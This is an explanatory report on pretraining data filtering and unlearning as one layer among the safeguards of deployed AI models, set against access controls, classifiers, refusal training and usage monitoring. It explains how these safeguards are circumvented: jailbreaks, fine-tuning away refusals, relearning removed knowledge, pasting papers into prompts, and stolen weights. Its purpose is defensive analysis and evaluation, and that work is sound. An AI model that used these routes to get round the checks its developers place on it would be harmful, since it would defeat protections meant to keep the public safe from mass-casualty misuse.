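# Data filtering and unlearning as one layer among the safeguards of a deployed AI model

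## The safeguards on a deployed model and the place of knowledge removal

Knowledge removal is any measure that leaves an AI model's weights without certain hazardous knowledge, or with that knowledge suppressed. It takes two forms. Data filtering deletes or masks hazardous text in the training data so the model does not learn it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it had. Developers consider both mainly for knowledge that could help someone cause mass casualties, and biological weapons are the usual test case.

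The best-known models already have other safeguards. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of these "closed-weight" models on their own servers, and customers use the models through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer can check accounts, filter requests and answers, and later review suspicious use. What knowledge removal adds depends on what those safeguards already catch and what is left when they fail.

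### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the function behaves. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, has it predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly after every error. The model acquires its knowledge of subjects such as virology and football this way. In post-training, the developer uses far fewer examples, along with feedback on the model's answers, to turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a model usually learns most of its capabilities in pretraining, and that the later stages only elicit and streamline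 them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Developers fine-tune their own models, some sell fine-tuning to customers as a service, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it without asking the developer.

Data filtering has to happen before the model is trained on the text, so a developer who later wants a different filter may have to retrain the model. Unlearning can start from a finished model. The two methods also differ in cost and durability, which affects the choice between them.

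### One request through a closed-weight service

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's flagship model. It lists troubleshooting a failed experiment on a respiratory virus as an example of the dual-use help (useful for medicine and for weapons) that OpenAI restricts.

The first safeguards are access controls on the account, which depend on the user's identity, institution, and record of past use, not on the wording of the request. Most users get the default restrictions. Eligible life-sciences organizations can apply to Trusted Access for Biology Research, under which OpenAI permits some dual-use answers after verifying the institution and reviewing the intended use. Monitoring continues, and the highest-risk help stays blocked. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a comparable arrangement, in which vetted organizations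 receive exemptions from certain classifier actions. Access controls can keep strangers away from a sensitive feature, but they do little against a vetted person who turns to misuse. Only the developer can change the rules, but an exemption may be tied to login credentials, so someone who steals the credentials may also get the exemption. For that reason, Anthropic pays outside firms to look for markets in leaked keys, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

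Next, an input classifier, which is a separate model, sorts requests into hazardous and acceptable. To build its classifiers, Anthropic listed which uses it prohibits, which relate to the threat but may be permissible, and which are plainly fine. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them. In 2025 these classifiers covered only biological weapons. OpenAI uses two classifiers in sequence. A fast one checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the generated answer with a list of threats to decide whether to block that answer.

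An input classifier judges a request only by its text. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same sentence, so the classifier will block some legitimate requests and let some hazardous ones through. The developer can retrain the classifier, change its threshold or switch it off for chosen customers, but users cannot.

A request that passes reaches the model with the rest of the conversation. Through refusal training, the developer has trained the model to decline harmful requests even though it may be able to answer them. OpenAI also trained Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and can enable a stricter boundary in high-risk settings so that the model declines a wider range of dual-use questions. Because refusal is a property of the weights, the developer or anyone else with the means to fine-tune the model can change it by further training.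 To measure what a model is capable of, developers make "helpful-only" versions without the usual refusals.

Knowledge removal acts at this same point, but it involves no decision about the request. If the model complies, it has less knowledge to draw on, and its answer is vague or wrong. A developer can quickly exempt a trusted virologist from a classifier, but restoring knowledge to the weights requires another model or more training.

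In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model while it writes. Activation classifiers track the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. When these suggest that harmful content may be coming, the service pauses the answer, and a second check either blocks it or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

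An output classifier then screens the answer. It can catch plainly hazardous replies to innocent-looking requests that the input classifier may miss, and it can block a reply before the user has all of it. The developer controls this safeguard too, and Anthropic reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on for exempted customers who show signs of misuse. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers against a newly found weakness in one to ten days, while a fundamental flaw may take weeks or months.

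The last safeguard is usage monitoring, the review of logged use. It can cover a series of conversations, while a real-time filter has to judge each one as it happens. The developer decides what to log and review, within the limits of its privacy commitments. Anthropic reports that its offline monitors perform better than its real-time classifiers because they can use more time and computing power, but they cannot intervene immediately. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then tighten the blocking, restrict access to biological capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

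A ban comes after the model has already answered, and whether that is too late depends on the threat. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon, so banning such a person after the third answer still prevents most of the help. A ban does nothing if the one fact the person needed was in an answer they already have. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough.

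### "Will not" and "cannot"

Refusal training teaches a model not to answer certain requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. Knowledge removal aims to make the model unable to answer, even if it is willing to. *Deep Ignorance*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that even if a jailbreak gets an unlearned model to cooperate, the model still lacks the knowledge that would make its cooperation dangerous.

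While the service works as intended, the user gets no useful answer whether a safeguard blocks the request or the model lacks the knowledge. But if someone steals the weights and runs them on another computer, the account checks, classifiers and logs no longer apply, because they were part of the developer's service. The effects of refusal training remain in the weights, but the thief can fine-tune them away. According to EleutherAI, safeguards developed for API models are trivial to bypass by fine-tuning once users have the weights, and people can even do it by accident. Knowledge missing from the model, however, stays missing until someone puts it back.

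Developers of closed-weight models work to prevent weight theft. OpenAI restricts outgoing network traffic and runs dedicated systems to detect attempts to copy weights out, while Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth and uses two-party authorization. Anthropic considers misuse through weight theft unlikely given these defenses. The case for removing knowledge from such a model depends partly on how far one trusts that judgment.

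Further training, called relearning, can restore knowledge that a developer removed from a model. The difficulty depends on how much suitable text the attacker has and how completely the knowledge was absent before relearning. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering resists tampering, and does not expect it to withstand fine-tuning on an unlimited amount of good data. On a closed-weight service, relearning requires fine-tuning access, which the developer controls.

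The other way removed knowledge can return requires no training. The model can read it in a scientific paper that a user pastes into the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Researchers study this with open-book tests, which supply the passage that contains the answer. Removing knowledge from the weights does not stop the model from using text it is given. But a pasted passage is part of the conversation, so an input classifier can screen it. At least in theory, knowledge removal and the classifier therefore cover different gaps.

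A model that gives wrong answers after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions do not bring out. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and look for traces of the knowledge inside the model as well as asking it questions. An unlearned model can therefore be anywhere between "will not answer" and "cannot answer", and we cannot tell where from its answers alone.

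### Layers and their holes

Developers combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's approach as layers of model refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. An earlier Anthropic plan described four layers, each meant to catch misuse that the previous ones missed. Both follow the principle of defense in depth, which places several safeguards along a route to harm so that all of them must fail before harm occurs.

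Neither OpenAI's summary nor the list of measures in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes knowledge removal. Such lists prove little about what a company does to its training data. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that some developers reported filtering for safety, but that none had described the method, the amount of text removed or a precise measure of the effect.

The standard picture of defense in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which Dung and Mai take from a 2000 paper by the psychologist James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. If the same way of asking gets past the input classifier, the refusal training and the output classifier, the three together protect against that attempt no better than one would.

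How much protection the layers provide together depends on whether they fail on the same attempts. Dung and Mai imagine ten protections that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always coincided. Their paper is about techniques for training AI systems that do not cause harm, rather than screening users, but the same reasoning applies here. Actual safeguards lie somewhere between those extremes, and finding out where takes both calculation and measurement.

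OpenAI trains the model's biological refusals separately from the classifiers and offline measures "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the safeguards fail in different cases. Two separately trained systems can still miss the same hazards if the same policy defines what counts as hazardous for both.

Knowledge removal plausibly fails in different cases from the other safeguards. A cleverly worded prompt may get past a classifier and the model's refusals, but wording alone does not add missing virology knowledge to the weights. Removal can fail when a user supplies the missing text, such as a paper, when someone fine-tunes the model, or when the filter missed a topic. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor a technique whose failures are unlike those of the others, even over a more reliable one that tends to fail along with them.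 By that standard, an imperfect form of removal could be worth more than a second good classifier, provided tests confirm that its failures are different.

### Testing with harmless stand-ins

Testing whether a model lacks knowledge of biological weapons requires asking it about them, and a public list of the questions and answers would help attackers. Developers therefore keep many of their tests private, so outside researchers cannot compare methods. The common workaround is to test for proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are closely related to the hazardous ones but acceptable to publish.

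Most of this research uses WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues wrote its questions about precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge. For instance, they count research on making existing pathogens more transmissible as a precursor to creating new ones. The topics include dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, methods for reconstructing viruses, and the engineering of viruses that carry genes into cells, which gene therapy also uses. One sample question asks which of four mutations often arises in a particular stretch of the poliovirus genome when the virus adapts to growth in cell culture.

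At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish. The team kept 122 sensitive biology questions as a private set, which it could use to check whether scores on the public questions track more dangerous knowledge. The paper reports 1,520 public questions in WMDP-Bio, while EleutherAI gives about 1,200, so anyone comparing scores between papers should first check that both used the same set.

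Each question has four options, so random guessing yields 25 percent. The tester normally counts the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Because the model cannot decline, the score reflects knowledge much more than willingness to answer, which makes it suitable for testing whether knowledge has been removed.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. They concede that many questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data, so a model may have memorized an answer without understanding it. They also concede that multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that only appear when a model works through a whole task. The benchmark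 does not test whether a model would reveal what it knows to a user in a helpful and timely way. In a deployed service, that also depends on the refusals and classifiers, and a WMDP-Bio score contains no information about the classifiers.

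## How to calculate what an added safeguard is worth

A low WMDP-Bio score is evidence that a model lacks certain knowledge. To decide whether removing that knowledge is worth the cost, a developer also needs to know how many harmful attempts get past the other safeguards and then fail because the model doesn't know the answer. If the classifiers already block every attempt that removal would defeat, the developer pays for removal without stopping any more attempts. The calculation starts with the ways people can access the model, because the safeguards differ between them.

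### Which safeguards remain on each route

Someone who wants harmful help can use a chat window, a fine-tuning service, or a stolen copy of the weights. The table below lists these routes and the safeguards that remain on each. Its entries follow from how the safeguards work, and a developer would have to redo them for its own service. "Internal use" covers staff who run the model on company systems, where an outsider might take over an account. An "insider" is an employee who deliberately misuses access to the weights or to the safeguards' settings.

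| Route | Access controls | Input and output classifiers | Refusal training | Usage monitoring | Knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat through the API | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Agent with search | Present | Present, but must also screen what the agent reads | Present | Present | Weaker, because the model can look up what it lacks |
| Fine-tuning service | Present | Present, but must also screen the training examples | Weaker, because training can wear it away | Present | Weaker, because of relearning |
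| Vetted access | Already passed | Partly off | Relaxed on some topics | Present | Present, unless vetted users get a model with the knowledge |
| Internal use | Staff permissions | Depends on the internal tool | Absent from helpful-only versions | Depends on the company's logs | Present, unless staff use a version with the knowledge |
| Insider | Already passed | The insider may be able to switch them off | The insider may be able to train it away | Present if the insider cannot alter the logs | Present until relearning |
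| Stolen or leaked weights | Absent | Absent | The thief can train it away | Absent | Present until relearning |

Removal adds the least protection in ordinary chat, where every other safeguard also applies, and the most on stolen weights, where the service's safeguards are gone. For an agent with search, protection depends heavily on whether the classifiers screen what the agent reads.

Counting the safeguards in a row does not give the protection on that route, because several of them may fail on the same attempts.

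### The joint failure rate

Take one route and group the safeguards already on it as A. Knowledge removal is B. For an attempt x, let a(x) be the chance that A fails to stop it and b(x) the chance that B fails. These are chances rather than a plain yes or no because a model may answer the same question differently on two tries, and because x may stand for a whole type of attempt. If the two outcomes are independent once x is fixed, both safeguards fail on x with chance a(x) times b(x). The joint failure rate is the average of that product over attempts X as they arrive:

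P(both fail) = E[a(X)b(X)] = pA·pB + Cov(a,b)

Here E means the average over kinds of attempt, weighted by how common each kind is. The average failure rates of the two safeguards are pA and pB. The last term is the covariance, which is the average of (a(X) − pA)(b(X) − pB). Multiplying out the product and averaging leaves E[a(X)b(X)] − pA·pB, which gives the formula.

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to be weak against the same attempts, and negative when B tends to be strong where A is weak. It is zero if either safeguard is equally likely to fail on every attempt. Multiplying the two average failure rates to get a joint rate assumes that the covariance is zero.

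Dividing the joint failure rate by pA gives the conditional failure rate, the share of attempts that get past removal among those that have already got past everything else:

P(B fails | A fails) = pB + Cov(a,b)/pA

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines the gain from a second safeguard as the first one's failure rate multiplied by one minus the second one's failure rate on inputs that the first lets through. This is the figure to use when deciding whether to add data filtering or unlearning. The gain is positive as long as the second safeguard blocks anything that the first lets through. If the two safeguards' failures are positively correlated, the gain is smaller than it would be if they were independent, but the correlation does not by itself make the second safeguard useless.

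The formula applies to two safeguards that face the same attempt, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a deployed service runs its safeguards in sequence, so one that alters the prompt changes what the next one receives. The formula can also understate the joint failure rate if x divides attempts into types too coarsely. If x means only "an expert's attempt", for example, some expert attempts will still be harder than others for both safeguards to stop, and this dependence adds to the covariance between types.

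The two averages alone give only a range for the joint failure rate. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of pA and pB, because every joint failure is also a failure of each safeguard. It also cannot fall below pA + pB − 1, or below zero if that sum is negative. With averages of 5.9 and 14 percent, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 5.9 percent, which is too wide a range to determine whether removal is worth having.

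For two components of the same type, the range is narrower. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, which works if at least one starts. If each pump fails with probability p, the system fails with a probability between p² and p. The probability is p² only if all operating conditions are equally stressful, and p if every set of conditions makes either all such pumps fail or none. Dung and Mai's ten imaginary layers illustrate the same two extremes.

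### Why separately built safeguards still fail together

A developer might hope to get a covariance of zero by having separate teams build the safeguards. Engineers of safety-critical software had the same hope in the 1970s and 1980s. They proposed having several teams write versions of the same program without communicating, then running all the versions at once and using the majority output. They reasoned that if the teams worked independently, their programs would fail independently.

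Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They imagined a large population of programmers and let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ)

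where p is the average failure rate of a single program and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all inputs are equally difficult, apart from some that never occur. Two programs that are independent on every single input will therefore fail together more often than p² whenever some inputs are harder than others.

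Their illustration uses two coins, each with a 40 percent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 percent chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails in 25 percent of trials. The true figure is 26 percent, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Neither toss affects the other, but if the first coin lands tails, the condition was probably the one that favors tails, so the second is more likely to land tails too.

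The error can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99 percent of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of uses. If failures were independent, a pair of programs would fail together on 0.00336 percent of uses, but the pair fails together on 0.37 percent, about 110 times as often. Nearly all the failures come from two rare inputs that most of the programs handle wrongly.

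Adding more programs also helps less than expected. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable but had not measured, and calculated that a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude. If failures were independent, the same vote would cut it by more than five orders of magnitude. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

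In this model, all the programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the others on average. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) drops that restriction. If teams have to use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between those patterns replaces the variance in the formula above. That covariance can be negative, in which case two safeguards fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

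Knowledge removal and a classifier use very different methods, so the Littlewood and Miller version is the right one for them, but it does not guarantee a low or negative covariance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI systems that write and check software, states that the covariance cannot be negative when both failure rates rise, or at least never fall, with the same underlying difficulty. The attacker's skill could be that shared difficulty. Someone who knows enough virology to make a dangerous request look routine may also know which missing facts to supply.

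### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The theory does not determine how large the effect is in real programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested it by having students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

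Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 cases in which two or more failed together, but there were 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer missed a case when working out the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of any problem might be harder than others, and that ordinary testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave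 the common ones.

The experiment covered only one small problem, most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result extends to other programs. Ghanem cites two preprints from 2026 that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial common failures.

Littlewood and colleagues stress that, in the same data, three programs combined by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as a single program. The result is therefore not a case against using several safeguards. However, some of those trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An average benefit across many possible combinations is weak evidence of how much a company gains from the one it has deployed.

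### An invented example

The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose 90 percent of harmful attempts through the API are crude and 10 percent are expert. "Existing safeguards" means every safeguard except removal. Removal fails when the model still gives useful help, for instance because the user supplied the missing text.

| | Crude attempts | Expert attempts | All attempts |
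|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Existing safeguards fail | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Removal fails | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Both fail | 0.1% | 25% | 2.59% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. For the existing safeguards, it is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. For both together, it is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.59%. Multiplying the existing safeguards' average by the added safeguard's average of 14% instead gives 5.9% × 14% = 0.83%, less than a third of the true figure. The difference of 1.76 percentage points is the covariance.

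Removal fails on 14 percent of all attempts, but on 44 percent of those that get past the existing safeguards (2.59 divided by 5.9). The rate is higher because removal works worst against experts, who make up 10 percent of the people who try but 85 percent of those who get past the existing safeguards, which stop nearly all the crude attempts. Removal still reduces the number of successful attempts from 59 to about 26 in every thousand. A developer who assumed that the safeguards fail independently would have expected about 8.

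Researchers measure the same dependence in different ways. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures, which is 3.1 here. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the correlation coefficient, which is only 0.22. Many readers would call that weak, even though there are about three times as many joint failures as predicted. The coefficient can reach 1 only when the two safeguards fail equally often, and in this example it could not exceed 0.62. Correlations are therefore hard to compare across pairs with different failure rates, and the conditional failure rate is easier to interpret.

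A developer who relies on the average failure rate can also improve the wrong thing. Suppose better removal halves the failure rate on crude attempts, from 10 to 5 percent. The average falls from 14 to 9.5 percent, which looks like an improvement in a test report, but the joint failure rate falls only from 2.59 to 2.55 percent. If the developer instead halves the failure rate on expert attempts, the average falls only to 11.5 percent, but the joint rate falls to 1.34 percent.

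A form of removal that failed on 15 percent of crude attempts and 5 percent of expert attempts would still average 14 percent, but its joint failure rate with the existing safeguards would be 0.39 percent, less than half of what independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller showed that such negative covariance is possible. Experiments would have to determine whether any real form of removal works better against experts than against beginners.

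The conditional failure rate also changes when the other safeguards improve. Engineers who assess redundant hardware use a related figure, the β-factor, which is the chance that a failure in one channel comes with failures in the others from a common cause. Littlewood mentions a claim that some data exist for values between 0.07 and 0.4, and he warns that the factor may rise as the individual channels get better. In the example, if new classifiers cut the existing safeguards' failure rate on crude attempts from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, removal's conditional failure rate likewise rises, from 44 to 49 percent, although removal itself has not changed. The developer would therefore have to recalculate the value of removal after every large improvement to the classifiers.

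Finally, the result depends on whether a safeguard that blocks one try will also block later ones. Littlewood notes that a program that fails on an input will always fail on it, while a pump may fail today in conditions where it worked yesterday. Suppose an expert asks the same question ten times, and the existing safeguards have a separate 50 percent chance of failing each time. The expert will get past them at least once in 99.9 percent of cases. If removal also had a separate 50 percent chance of failing on each try, the expert would get a useful answer 94 percent of the time. But if removal fails on half of all topics because the filter missed them, and holds on the other half however often the expert asks, the figure is 50 percent. A test that asks each question only once cannot distinguish between these two cases.

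### Stolen weights and the total across routes

For stolen weights, a(x) is 1 for every attempt, because none of the existing safeguards holds against a thief. A constant has zero covariance with any variable, so the joint failure rate equals removal's own failure rate on thieves' attempts. That rate would be 14 percent if the mix of crude and expert attempts were the same as on the API. But people who can steal and run a large model are probably more expert than the usual mix, so the experts' rate of 50 percent is a safer assumption, and relearning could raise it further.

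At 50 percent, removal prevents half of the successes with stolen weights, or 50 in every hundred attempts, compared with 3.3 in every hundred through the API. An attempt with stolen weights therefore counts about fifteen times as much in the case for removal as one through the API, before accounting for how likely theft is or how much harm follows.

The expected harm from each route is the expected number of attempts, times the share of attempts on which all the safeguards fail, times the harm from each success. Calculating this with and without removal, and adding up the differences across routes, gives the harm that removal prevents. Again with invented figures, suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year through the API, and each success causes one unit of harm. Suppose also a 1 percent chance that someone steals the weights that year and then makes 200 attempts, for an expected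 2 attempts. Each success with stolen weights causes 10 units of harm, because nobody can cut off the thief's access after the third answer.

| Route | Expected attempts | Harm per success | Expected harm without removal | Expected harm with removal | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat through the API | 1,000 | 1 | 59 | 25.9 | 33.1 |
| Stolen weights | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 79 | 35.9 | 43.1 |

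A full calculation would have a line for every route in the first table. For an agent with search, removal would fail close to 100 percent of the time on facts the agent can find and read, so that line would add little. For a vetted user, the existing safeguards would have a high failure rate because the developer has relaxed them, but there would probably be few harmful attempts.

None of these inputs is certain, so the developer should change them one at a time and see how far the total moves.

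| Input changed | Value in the example | Range tried | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft in a year | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 34.1 to 133.1 |
| Expert share of API attempts | 10% | 2% to 30% | 23.8 to 91.3 |
| Removal's failure rate on expert attempts, both routes | 50% | 90% to 25% | 15.1 to 60.6 |
| Existing safeguards' failure rate on expert attempts | 50% | 10% to 90% | 23.1 to 63.1 |
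| Removal's failure rate on crude attempts | 10% | 20% to 5% | 42.2 to 43.6 |

The chance of theft affects the result most, mainly because it is so uncertain. Doubling it would add only 10 units, while doubling the expert share of API attempts would add 24. But a developer may have no good reason to prefer an estimate of 1 percent to one of 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and across that range the value of removal varies by a factor of four. Changing the harm from each success with stolen weights by the same factor would have the same effect, since the calculation multiplies the two. If the downsides of removal were equivalent to 40 units of harm, it would be worth adding only if the chance of theft was above about 0.7 percent.

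Testers can measure how often removal fails against experts, although no test of the model can measure the chance of theft. The failure rate against experts matters on both routes in the example, while the failure rate against crude attempts hardly affects the total. A developer with money for one more test of removal should therefore spend it on skilled testers and on the kinds of attempt that already get past the classifiers.

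## How to choose a method of removal

The calculation so far uses a single failure rate for removal on each kind of attempt, but the rate depends on the method, and especially on how fine-tuning affects the model. A developer can filter documents before pretraining, confine hazardous knowledge to separate weights during pretraining, unlearn it afterwards, or train a new model to imitate an unlearned one. Unlearning takes the fewest resources to try and to redo, but it is the easiest for an attacker to reverse.

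### Filtering documents before pretraining

To filter documents, a developer scores each one with a classifier, deletes those that score above a chosen threshold and pretrains on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless science.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's test of this on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They count six classification methods, which they list under five headings:

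- **Fine-tuned classifier.** A small language model trained on labeled harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with instructions to flag text that violates a written set of rules. The team tried two sets.
- **Holdout loss.** A comparison of how well two models predict a document. One is an ordinary model and the other specializes in CBRN text, either through fine-tuning or through harmful documents in its prompt. If the specialist predicts the document much better, the document is probably harmful.
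- **FastText.** A very cheap classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words.
- **Name matching.** A count of how densely a document mentions terms from a list of sensitive names.

The team had no labeled documents to test these classifiers on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A helpful-only version of the same model wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The team then calculated each classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and has a maximum of 1. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the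 small fine-tuned model, either alone or combined with the prompted classifier or name matching.

To measure the effect of filtering, the team pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. It drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (±0.4 points each). Performance did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge.

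Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The larger figure comes from counting only the accuracy above the 25 percent that random guessing would yield:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew 11.6 percent of the answers and the filtered one knew 7.7 percent. The estimated reduction is also rough, and could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent if both accuracies moved by their full margins of error in opposite directions.

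The unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge, so the experiment can't show how much the same filter would remove from a flagship model that answers most of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues also don't establish how far fine-tuning or text in the prompt would reverse the reduction.

### Why the best-scoring classifier made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues found that the filter with the prompted classifier added did worst. Models trained with it scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained with no filter. They offer two possible reasons for this unexpected result. The first is that real training documents differ from the artificial ones used to test the classifier, which were all a chatbot's answers to exam questions. The second is that the boundary of what counts as harmful may be too subtle to state in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labeled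 examples.

There may also be a simpler reason. Anthropic calls the combination a "2-step classifier", which suggests that the filter deleted a document only if both classifiers flagged it. At a given threshold for the first classifier, adding such a second check can only reduce the number of documents removed. Every hazardous document that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly cleared would then have stayed in the training data. That would explain why the filter achieved nothing, and the slight rise above the unfiltered score could be noise.

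Whichever explanation is right, a difference of 0.02 in F1 on artificial text was a poor predictor of the result. The team read samples of the real documents that its filter flagged and found that they matched the intended topics. This checked for wrongly deleted text but not for hazardous text the filter missed. A developer choosing between filters should label a sample of real documents, including some that the filter passed, and should pretrain pairs of small models if it has the resources.

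Filtering takes little computation. EleutherAI reported that its classifier stage used 0.83 percent as much as training. Correcting a mistake takes more. If the filter missed hazardous text, the developer must retrain the model or fall back on unlearning. If it deleted too much, the developer can train the model further on the missing text, though *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this may work less well than including the text in pretraining. Masking individual words or word pieces can reduce the loss of harmless text, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that this was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as an unlearning method.

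### Confining the knowledge to weights the developer can delete

Filters miss some hazardous text, such as a paragraph of virology in a document about farming. Gradient routing is an attempt to cope with this. After each prediction in training, the computer calculates a gradient, the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes depending on the text, so hazardous text mostly changes a part of the model that the developer has reserved for it.

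In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add extra neurons to certain layers, train the model from scratch while steering the updates from selected words into those neurons, and then delete the neurons. A short round of training on harmless text repairs the damage.

The first test of routing used a tiny model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention forests or trees standing in for hazardous text. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it somewhat worsened the model's performance on the other stories. When every label was correct, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining.

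They attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labeled text builds useful features in the reserved neurons. When the model later trains on unlabeled text about the same subject, those features already help predict it, which leaves less error to correct by changing other weights.

The team also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing just 20 virology-related words and word pieces such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first hurt the model's predictions of general text more than its predictions of hazard-related biology papers. After the repair and retraining on two of those papers, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher than before on the biology text and 0.032 higher on general text. The increase on biology text was nearly as large when the team excluded the 20 routed words, so the effect went beyond those words.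 Still, two papers are a very light relearning test, and a somewhat higher prediction error doesn't show that the model is useless to an attacker.

Selective gradient masking, a refinement that Shilov and colleagues developed with researchers at Anthropic, sorts training text into three groups. Text that a classifier confidently labels as hazardous can change only the reserved weights. For text it confidently labels as harmless, training temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

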